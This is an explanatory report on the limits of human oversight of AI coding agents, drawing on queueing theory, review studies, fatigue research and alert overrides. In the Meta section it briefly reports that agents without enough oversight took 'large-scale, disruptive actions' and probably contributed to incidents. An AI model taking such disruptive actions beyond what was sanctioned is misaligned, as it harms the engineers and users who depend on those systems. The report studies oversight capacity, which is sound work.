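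Pu and colleagues argue that leaving a running agent differs from an ordinary interruption, in which a person puts one task down, does another and then has to get back into the first. The person still has to keep track of the agent while doing something else, since it may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. Each participant in their study worked on one assigned task at a time, so attention could be considerably more divided when someone supervises many agents.

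A survey by Long and colleagues comes closer to the experience of running a fleet of agents. It covered 16 developers who were about to test the team's dashboard. Fourteen found switching between sessions mentally taxing, 15 had difficulty reconstructing the decisions their agents had made, and 11 said they spent effort working out how far the work had progressed. Later, after working across several sessions with their ordinary tools for up to 20 minutes, the developers rated the statement that switching disrupted their focus 4.5 out of 7 on average. All but one considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. Their answers are good evidence that switching bothers people who are learning to run fleets, but they don't show how much time those people lose to it.

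### What switching does to the fan-out

In the example used earlier, an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of five. Suppose the supervisor also takes 3 minutes on each return to find the session, recall the task and catch up. Each run then takes 8 minutes of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1, or 3.5. The supervisor can review at most 7.5 results an hour, down from 12. With three agents the supervisor has some time to spare, but with four each result waits 4 minutes.

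The three minutes is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Cost of each switch | Fan-out | Most results reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 5.0 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 4.3 | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 minutes | 2.3 | 4 |
| 23 minutes | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The 0.6 seconds measured with the video recorder is too short to matter in practice. If each switch took the full 23 minutes, one person couldn't run even two agents efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with developers regularly keeping three sessions going. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and a supervisor could narrow the range by timing a few returns to a session.

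Switching reduces fan-out most when runs are short. An agent that works for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention also has a fan-out of five. Adding a 3-minute switch lowers it to two, because each stop now takes 4 minutes of the supervisor's time instead of 1. An agent that often stops to ask quick questions can therefore take up more of the supervisor's time than answering them requires.

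Interaction time normally includes some catching up, so the calculation has to keep the two separate. If someone times a session from opening it to leaving it, the result already includes most of the catching up, and adding three minutes for catching up would count that part twice.

Switching time probably also grows with the number of agents, as interaction time did with the number of robots in Olsen and Wood's experiments, so a fixed estimate of three minutes would be too low for large fleets.

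### Mental fatigue

The largest survey on the strain of overseeing AI tools is the Boston Consulting Group's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which covered 1,488 US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 per cent of those who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". The researchers call this "AI brain fry". Participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

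The question is an imprecise measure. It asks whether people have *ever* felt this way, so someone who was exhausted for one afternoon counts the same as someone who is exhausted every week. It also names the cause, so respondents have to judge whether AI made them tired and whether they had used too much of it.

The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight put in 14 per cent more mental effort than others, and had 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. People who had experienced brain fry reported 39 per cent more major errors. All of these figures are self-reported, and a survey like this can't easily separate the effect of oversight from that of a heavy workload, which could lead people both to use more AI and to feel more tired. The Decoder also points out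 that BCG advises companies on adopting AI.

In the survey, people's sense of their own productivity rose with the number of AI tools they used at the same time, peaked at three and fell beyond four. This supports the idea that people feel less productive when they juggle too much AI, but it doesn't show how many agents one person can supervise. A developer with eight Claude Code sessions is using only one tool, so the peak at three tools doesn't explain why developers typically run three sessions.

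Brain fry was also much more common in marketing (26 per cent) than in legal departments (6 per cent). Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 per cent lower. The researchers distinguish burnout, which is emotional exhaustion, from brain fry, so AI might relieve burnout while causing brain fry.

Some practitioners blame the switching itself. Bonacci, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that the more fragmented your attention becomes, "the less you actually ship". But keeping people on one task doesn't necessarily make the work less tiring. Pu and colleagues also gave their participants a side chat for asking about the agent's work and planning the next step while they waited. With the chat, participants spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs, down from 35 per cent, and their median rating of how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to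 3 out of 7. Their median rating of mental demand, however, rose from 2.5 to 5. Part of the strain seems to come from thinking continuously about an agent's decisions, which a supervisor would feel even without looking away.

### Batching, notes and practice

Supervisors can lose less time and attention to switching by letting results wait and reviewing several together. If two results come from the same project, the supervisor may need only one 3-minute return for both, which cuts the time per result from 8 minutes to 6.5 and raises the limit from 7.5 results an hour to 9.2. Batching also lets the supervisor finish one review before looking at the next request, which should leave less attention residue. But the agents spend more time idle. If they work in pairs and each pair waits for a joint review, the supervisor needs about five agents to reach 9.2 results an hour.

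The saving depends on the two results having something in common. Mark told Gallup that interruptions about the work a person is already doing can be beneficial, which is a reason to keep the agents on one project. But their work is then more likely to conflict. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository (a project's shared store of code) took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Assigning agents to separate parts of one project may be the best compromise.

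Notes can help the supervisor remember what would otherwise be forgotten. If Altmann and Trafton are right about cues, a note works best when the supervisor writes it before leaving and sees it immediately on returning. For example, "Check that skipped records appear in the error log" would remind Amelia what she was thinking. A summary that the agent writes afterwards can cover what has changed, but not a doubt she never recorded. Writing a note takes time, but if a one-minute note cut the catching up from three minutes to one, the switch would take two minutes in total and the fan-out would rise from 3.5 to 3.9.

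Practice probably helps, but it doesn't remove the strain. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, and all of them still described coordination and monitoring as a burden. One said that running several features at once soon left your brain "fried". The interviews didn't compare them with beginners, so they can't show how much worse the burden was when these developers started.

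Experienced users may also learn which tasks are easy to leave and return to. Two of the people making videos in Pu and colleagues' study opened a second agent while they waited and used it productively to think up a restaurant name and design a logo. These tasks required almost no knowledge of what the first agent was doing. Amelia could do the same with a small, self-contained ticket, but she would still need to understand the import program to answer her retry agent's questions.

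## What happens when work arrives faster than it can be reviewed?

Finished work starts to pile up well before a supervisor runs out of time to review it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, uses two rates to explain why. The arrival rate is how many results reach the supervisor in an hour, and the review rate is how many the supervisor could review in an hour of steady work. Dividing the arrival rate by the review rate gives the utilisation, the share of time the supervisor spends reviewing.

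### Why delays grow before the limit

Suppose reviews take five minutes on average, so the review rate is 12 an hour. Results arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are very long. The standard formula for such a queue is:

average time in the system = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

At 10 arrivals an hour, a result spends an average of 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, in the system. Five of those minutes are the review itself and the other 25 are waiting. Little's law then gives the average number of results waiting or under review:

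average number in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

Ten an hour for half an hour makes five.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system | Supervisor's spare time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 1 | 30 min |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min | 5 | 10 min |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 min | 19 | 3 min |

The supervisor can keep up in all three cases, but the delays differ greatly. At 10 results an hour, nothing would wait if they came exactly six minutes apart and each review took exactly five minutes. But random arrivals come in clusters, which the supervisor can only work off in spare time. A supervisor who falls ten minutes behind needs about 20 minutes to catch up at 6 arrivals an hour, an hour at 10, and more than three hours at 11.4, by which time another cluster has probably arrived.

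If work arrives faster than the 12 items an hour a reviewer can check, the backlog keeps growing and has no stable average. At 15 an hour, it grows by three every hour, or 24 in an eight-hour day.

Little's law holds for any queue that isn't steadily growing or shrinking, however randomly work arrives or gets reviewed, so a supervisor can use it to estimate the wait without timing individual changes. If 30 changes are usually waiting and people finish ten a day, a change spends about three days in the queue.

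The other figures depend on one person reviewing one result at a time, the average review taking the same time however long the queue gets, and each result needing only one review. If the supervisor sends work back to an agent after a quarter of reviews and it returns later, 10 new results an hour require about 13 reviews an hour, which is more than the supervisor can do. The averages also describe the long run. At 11.4 results an hour, a queue that starts empty would take more than a hundred working hours to settle at an average of around 19, so someone who clears the queue every evening would see a shorter one.

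### Agents that stop until someone reviews their work

We have assumed so far that work keeps arriving however long the review queue gets. That fits a team whose agents all send changes to the same few reviewers, or a background agent that starts its next ticket as soon as it finishes the last. But many agents stop until their supervisor responds, so a long queue slows the arrival of new work.

In the earlier example, with 20-minute runs and five-minute reviews, the fan-out is five, so ten agents still produce only 12 reviewed results an hour. By Little's law, each agent's cycle is ten agents divided by 12 results an hour, or 50 minutes. Each agent runs for 20 of those minutes (40 per cent of the time), waits for 25 and spends five under review.

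When run and review times vary at random, the reviewer gets through 11.9 results an hour with ten agents, compared with 9.6 with five. Doubling the fleet raises output by about a quarter, and the ten agents run only about 40 per cent of the time.

This queue can never hold more than ten results, which makes the overload easier to overlook because agents sit idle instead of the list growing. Like the fan-out formula, the calculation assumes an endless supply of tasks and a supervisor who only reviews.

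### What can give way

When agents could produce more work than people can review, people can leave agents idle, let the backlog grow or review each result more quickly. They can also start fewer tasks or pass some of the reviewing to other people or an automated reviewer.

Quicker reviews are tempting because, when a reviewer is near capacity, a small cut in review time greatly reduces delays. At 11.4 arrivals an hour, shortening the average review from five minutes to four reduces the average time in the system from 100 minutes to 17. Keeping five-minute reviews but adding a second reviewer to the same queue would reduce it to under seven, but that takes up another person's day. Starting fewer tasks also works well. Going from 11.4 to 10 an hour means 12 per cent fewer results, but each gets through 70 minutes sooner on average.

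### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence of which of these happens in practice comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

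Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company had grown too, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each one probably took longer to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
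|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company handled the extra work mostly by passing it to automated reviewers. People reviewed more than before, but not nearly enough to keep up. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. But commented reviews per person barely changed while the load doubled, which suggests that people had little capacity for more of them.

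Delays also grew at first, peaking in 2025, when the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to merging. This figure fell in early 2026, but He and colleagues found that this was because more work bypassed careful review. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the increase.

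It's harder to say how much of the doubling came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide changes by tracking colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. However, developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compared new users only with people who hadn't started yet, found average increases of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

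Developers could also have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces or working longer hours. But pull requests grew larger, which is evidence against splitting, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers had twice as much to review whatever the cause.

### Reviews in open-source projects

Studies of open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code, also find that a lot of work gets little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from contributors who didn't own any of the code, and these went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Some closed pull requests may have been rejected rather than merged, so the finding doesn't show that most of this code went into use unread.

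Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of whether reviewers are coping. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging. In the open-source projects, pull requests written with AI closed faster. Overloading reviewers can lead to either result, depending on whether work has to wait for them or can bypass them.

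Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line of code had fallen. This rate was far lower for accounts that run automated fleets. However, comments per line would also fall if AI wrote the same feature in more lines and people reviewed it just as carefully. The decline is also part of the researchers' case for a new kind of audit they are proposing.

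### How to read a flat revert rate

At the company with the doubling target, quality measures barely changed as human review decreased. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the new arrangement had let through many obviously broken changes, developers would have had to undo them and the share of reverts should have risen.

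The merge rate is weaker evidence because the review process behind it had changed. An automated reviewer that approves almost everything would produce a high merge rate.

A stable revert rate can also hide an increase in failures. If 2 per cent of changes are reverts, 1,000 changes include 20 reverts and 3,100 include 62, and somebody has to deal with each one. At this company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times with AI use while all pull requests rose about 1.8 times, so the number of reverts grew even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests.

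The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that are fixed without undoing the original change. Suppose reviewers used to catch both crashes and poor design decisions. If they stop reading the code, automated tests may still catch most of the crashes, but a poor design could stay in the code for months. By the time someone finds it, so much other code may depend on it that they write a fix instead of reverting the change.

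He and colleagues therefore also looked for fixes. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers were busier in general after these changes, and not noticeably busier with repairs. The researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and they didn't count fixes by colleagues. They concluded that there was no sudden drop in quality, and these measures can't support much more than that.

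### The rise in incidents at Meta

Reverts might miss damage that seems to show up in Meta's incidents. According to the Blockworks newsletter *AI makes work (for now)*, coding agents "have caused a 40% increase" in major technical and security incidents at the company, and programmers spend 70% more time dealing with urgent problems.

Incidents at Meta rose 40 per cent in a year, according to internal posts cited in TechSpot's account of a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026). Reuters reviewed scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and talked to more than 20 people who knew the company's workings. The increase came during a period of heavy agent use, but the claim that agents caused all of it appeared only when others retold the story.

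The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that some Meta teams also lost 30 to 40 per cent of their people and struggled to cope, and that engineers with critical knowledge moved to labelling data for AI. Having fewer experienced people could lead to more incidents even if agents wrote no code.

But the cuts can't be the whole explanation, because infrastructure teams had been raising concerns about AI-generated code since March and the layoffs came on 20 May 2026. TechSpot quotes an April post saying that agents without enough oversight took "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Agents probably contributed to the problem, though nobody outside Meta can say how much.

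Whether quality seems to have improved also depends on what the incidents are compared with. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 per cent, according to a post by its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. If incidents rose 40 per cent over the same period, engineers on call had 40 per cent more emergencies to handle, but there were less than half as many incidents per code change. Incidents per feature would have stayed about the same, because new or upgraded features for users rose only 36 per cent.

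### From writing code to releasing it

The gap at Meta between code changes and finished features also appears in a much larger study. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

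| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding up the effects of successive tools, the researchers found that commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, but the two totals don't cover the same tools. The commit total includes 34 percentage points from agents that work independently in the background, the kind that make large fleets possible, and the study has no estimate of their effect on releases. Without these agents, the rise in commits is about 145 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

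Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They chose the model's two main settings to fit the results for autocomplete. With those settings, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59 per cent if people put in no more effort there. At the middle stages, agents did better than the model predicted, which the researchers attribute to agents helping with more than writing code.

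However, the study didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing, and other explanations could account for part of the gap. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a developer who puts twice as many improvements into each monthly release has shipped more without releasing more often. The increase in releases also varied by tool, and was 29 per cent for people using Claude Code and close to zero for those using the other two agents in the comparison.

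People may also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. To test this, the researchers looked at two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a 23 per cent increase. A burst of activity could therefore explain some of the 109 per cent increase that followed adopting agents, but not most of it.

Most of the drop also comes before a pull request exists. With agents, lines of code increase by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Colleagues who review pull requests can't have caused the drop from 741 to 65 per cent. The developer's own checking may explain it, along with code that the agent wrote and then replaced.

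### When review is the bottleneck

Review is a bottleneck if more reviewing would lead to more finished work. None of these studies tested this by adding reviewers, so the answer has to be inferred from what happened when the amount of code increased.

At He and colleagues' company, careful human review was a bottleneck only for the code that had to go through it, and the company let a growing share of code skip that review. A company can remove the limit this way whenever it likes, so a rising number of merged changes is poor evidence of whether people are keeping up.

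In older code, review may not have been the main limit. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44 per cent in the company's newer repositories but by about 12 per cent in those from before 2022, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Developers working in the older repositories may still spend most of their time figuring out what to change.

One person can supervise the fewest agents when reviewing work takes longer than generating it. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, and one saw "the bottleneck clearly moving to review". Another, a software architect, said reviewing a feature an AI had written in one go took three to four times as long as generating it. At that ratio, the fan-out is about 1.3, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting. Five people are too few to establish what is typical,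 but at the architect's ratio, one person couldn't supervise a fleet doing that kind of work without reviewing less.

How much review the work needs depends on its purpose. The same architect told Stolze and Strässle that a short-lived prototype may not require anyone to understand its code line by line, while moving a database requires someone to understand every statement. A supervisor could therefore run many agents on prototypes and only one on the database.

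Other stages can hold up work that needs little review. No person was reviewing the changes made by Blahunka's overnight agents, but the agents still spent much of their time on tests and builds. Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025's surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them, a problem that faster code review would not have solved.

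## How well do people judge when the queue is long and time is short?

A reviewer who gets twice as many changes in the same working hours has half as long for each, and will probably miss a larger share of the faults. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. People also miss a larger share when faults are rare, and sometimes when they have been checking for a long time.

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 changes a week and ten of them (5 per cent) are faulty. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faulty changes, two get through, but if the catch rate is 50 per cent, five do.

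If the volume doubles to 400 changes, 20 of them faulty, a reviewer who still catches 80 per cent of the faults misses four. But reviewing 200 changes at six minutes each already takes 20 hours, and fitting 400 into the same time leaves three minutes each. If the reviewer then catches only half of the faults, ten get through, five times as many as with 200 changes. To keep the number at two, the reviewer would have to catch 90 per cent in half the time per change.

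The reviewer could also spend the full six minutes on half of the changes and accept the rest unread. If that half is chosen at random, 12 faults get through, ten of them in unread changes, which is slightly worse than hurrying through everything. But if the reviewer can pick out a half that contains 16 of the 20 faults, about seven get through.

### Two reasons for missing a fault

A reviewer may miss a fault because they can't tell it from sound code, or because they have a slight suspicion and don't object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, gives each of these a number. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones. The criterion, written *c*, is how reluctant the person is to object. Both depend on the hit rate *H* (the share of faulty changes that the reviewer objects to) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the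 share of sound changes that the reviewer objects to):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Here are three reviewers with the same 200 changes:

| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 10) | Sound changes objected to (of 190) | *d′* | *c* |
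|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 19 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Equally able but more reluctant to object | 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Equally willing to object but less able | 5 | 63 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The less able reviewer sends back 63 sound changes, and somebody is likely to notice. The reluctant reviewer misses as many faults as the less able one but objects only eight times a week, compared with 27 for the careful reviewer, so work moves faster and there is less to argue about. A careful reviewer could become reluctant without getting any worse at reading code.

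Time pressure can lower sensitivity, because a person in a hurry gathers less evidence. Rare faults mainly raise the criterion.

### Radiologists who had to read faster

In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They had six major misses in the 60 scans read at normal speed and 16 in the 60 read faster. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed. Misses rose by a factor of 2.7, close to the rise from two missed faults to five assumed in the example, which makes that assumption plausible. But with only five readers, the true factor could be much smaller or larger.

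Other results suggest that experts can work somewhat faster without losing much accuracy. Radiologists miss more cancers on chest X-rays when they look for one second or less than when they look for at least four, but in some experiments they did as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. When 14 radiologists read batches of 30 images at different speeds, nearly all coped with half their usual time, though they said they couldn't have kept it up. They also raised fewer false alarms under pressure, which suggests that some of them had become more reluctant to flag a problem.

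In everyday practice, the link between time and accuracy looks weaker still. Across the 4,862 bowel scans in *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists who took longer over scans they judged normal found slightly more polyps, but a 16 per cent increase in time went with only a 1 per cent increase in detection. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, Lazic found that radiologists had spent about as long on reports with errors as on reports without them, averaging 25.8 and 25.0 minutes respectively for CT scans.

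These figures can't rule out that rushing causes errors, because radiologists in practice largely set their own pace. They presumably spend longer on difficult scans, which are also the easiest to misread, and this could hide the benefit of the extra time. A supervisor with a full review queue is more like the five radiologists who had to double their speed.

### How fast people can inspect code

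Software teams have measured inspection speed in lines of code per hour since long before AI wrote any of it. In a formal code inspection, a team reads the code in advance and then goes through it looking for errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives a general rule of no more than two hours at a time, at about 100 to 200 lines an hour, and summarises measurements from the 1990s. Russell's cover the widest range of speeds. The last column below multiplies the first two:

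| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors who went five times as fast as the slowest ones found about as many errors an hour, so they found only about a fifth as many per line of code. Basili and Perricone found a similar fall over a narrower range of speeds, from 1.6 errors per 100 lines at 50 lines an hour to 0.6 at 200.

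The five-minute review used in earlier calculations is fast by this standard. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request had grown to 61 changed lines, and reviewing that many in five minutes means reading about 730 lines an hour. At 100 to 200 lines an hour, the same review would take 18 to 37 minutes. An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 18 minutes of review has a fan-out of about two, compared with five when the review takes five minutes.

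However, inspection rates can exaggerate how much speed causes inspectors to miss errors, because teams may go faster through clean code, which contains fewer errors to find. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors covered about 630 lines an hour and still found what the researchers considered a reasonable number of defects. The line count included blank lines and comments, and the inspectors used checklists that showed each of them which parts to concentrate on.

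Slow inspection also misses defects. At one organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), colleagues inspected a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68 per cent of the defects. The careful reviewer in the example, who catches 80 per cent, therefore finds a larger share than some real teams working at about the recommended pace.

### When most of the work is sound

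People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a search task in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, rare targets appeared 2 to 5 per cent of the time, about as often as faults in the 200 changes. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards saying nothing was there, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average, but the direction was very consistent.

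More time doesn't seem to solve this problem. Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to make the shift larger but found no reliable difference. Wolfe's group forced people to answer more slowly, but this did not improve detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A reviewer with a nearly empty queue could therefore still miss rare faults.

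The effect may be weaker in code review than in the laboratory, because code reviewers seldom learn right away whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people got this feedback after every image, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They observed 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, keeping reviewers interested would help more than telling them to object more readily.

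Rare faults don't cancel out the benefit of better agents. If an improved agent introduced faults into only 1 per cent of the week's 200 changes, two would be faulty. A reviewer so used to good work that they missed both would let through the same number as the careful reviewer does now, but would have spent 20 hours on review that caught nothing.

### Long sessions and tired judges

The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance the longer someone stays on a task. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity, the share of sound cases a person correctly passes. It depends on how long the person has been working, whereas the effect of haste depends on the time spent on each change, and the rare-fault effect depends on the share of changes that are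 faulty. Someone who took ten minutes over every change, with half of them faulty, could still get worse after two hours.

In classic vigilance experiments, people wait for a brief signal, such as a blip on a radar screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images, by contrast, stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Finished code does too, but a supervisor watching several running agents is more like a radar operator, because a harmful command may scroll past in a second.

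Specialists who read medical images for hours show little sign of a steep decline. In British breast screening, they read 30 to 50 women's mammograms in a batch, at about two women a minute (*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*). In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined over 170,000 cases from seven readers. The rate at which readers called women back for more tests was 2.3 per cent higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The readers may have found more cancers when fresh, or they may just have been more willing to call women back.

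Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they fall back on easy or safe choices. In the best-known study, Danziger and colleagues found that Israeli judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Refusing parole leaves things as they are, which makes it the easier choice for a tired judge. Critics mainly argued that the researchers had overestimated the effect, and a later, unpublished study found a weaker one.

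Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues ran a stronger test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses before seeing the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and both groups took calls more or less at random from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls. The researchers expected them to rate cases as more urgent and to choose their own usual rating more often.

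They found almost no difference. On all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. Comparing calls only by time of day would have suggested that fatigue did matter, because nurses rated 14.8 per cent of calls as most urgent at around eight in the morning and 21.1 per cent around midnight. The researchers think that sicker people may call later in the day. The parole data could have misled people in the same way if the cases before and after a break differed.

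The median call lasted 6.6 minutes, so the nurses' work is more like a series of short code reviews than searching images is. But the researchers didn't know whether each rating was correct, so the nurses could have kept rating cases the same way while making more mistakes. The nurses also had software to guide their questions.

### Alerts that people override

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software gives them. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study by Bryant and colleagues at two university hospitals, where doctors overrode 93 per cent of alerts about drug interactions and allergies (2,280 of 2,455). Topaz and colleagues found that the share of allergy alerts overridden at two medical centres rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013.

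*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that an override can be the right decision. The alert may repeat an earlier one, or the doctor may know of an exception. Suppose only 5 per cent of those 2,455 alerts, or about 123, had mattered. The doctors acted on 175, so they could have caught every important alert or missed most of them, and the override rate would have been 93 per cent either way.

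A supervisor who allows 93 per cent of an agent's approval prompts may be judging sensibly or may have approval fatigue. To tell which, somebody has to check how many of the allowed actions should have been refused.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, or they may stop responding because they have seen the same alert so often. Running fewer agents would help an overloaded supervisor, but one who has seen the same harmless prompt 50 times needs fewer repeats.

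### Checking AI advice against the clock

Time pressure can make people lean more on AI advice, including when it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

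| Condition | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| Countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The AI's estimates improved accuracy overall, although everyone used them in the second round, so practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. But by that measure, experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 cases, or 7 per cent. They switched from wrong to right after seeing a correct estimate in only 29 cases.

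There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown. But the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Their average error in the harmful cases also rose, from 19 points to 28, though 19 cases in each condition are too few to support a firm conclusion. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

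Extra time doesn't reliably make people more independent of AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people with longer to decide were more likely to drop their first judgement for the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide, yet tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. People may use the extra time to find reasons to agree with the AI.

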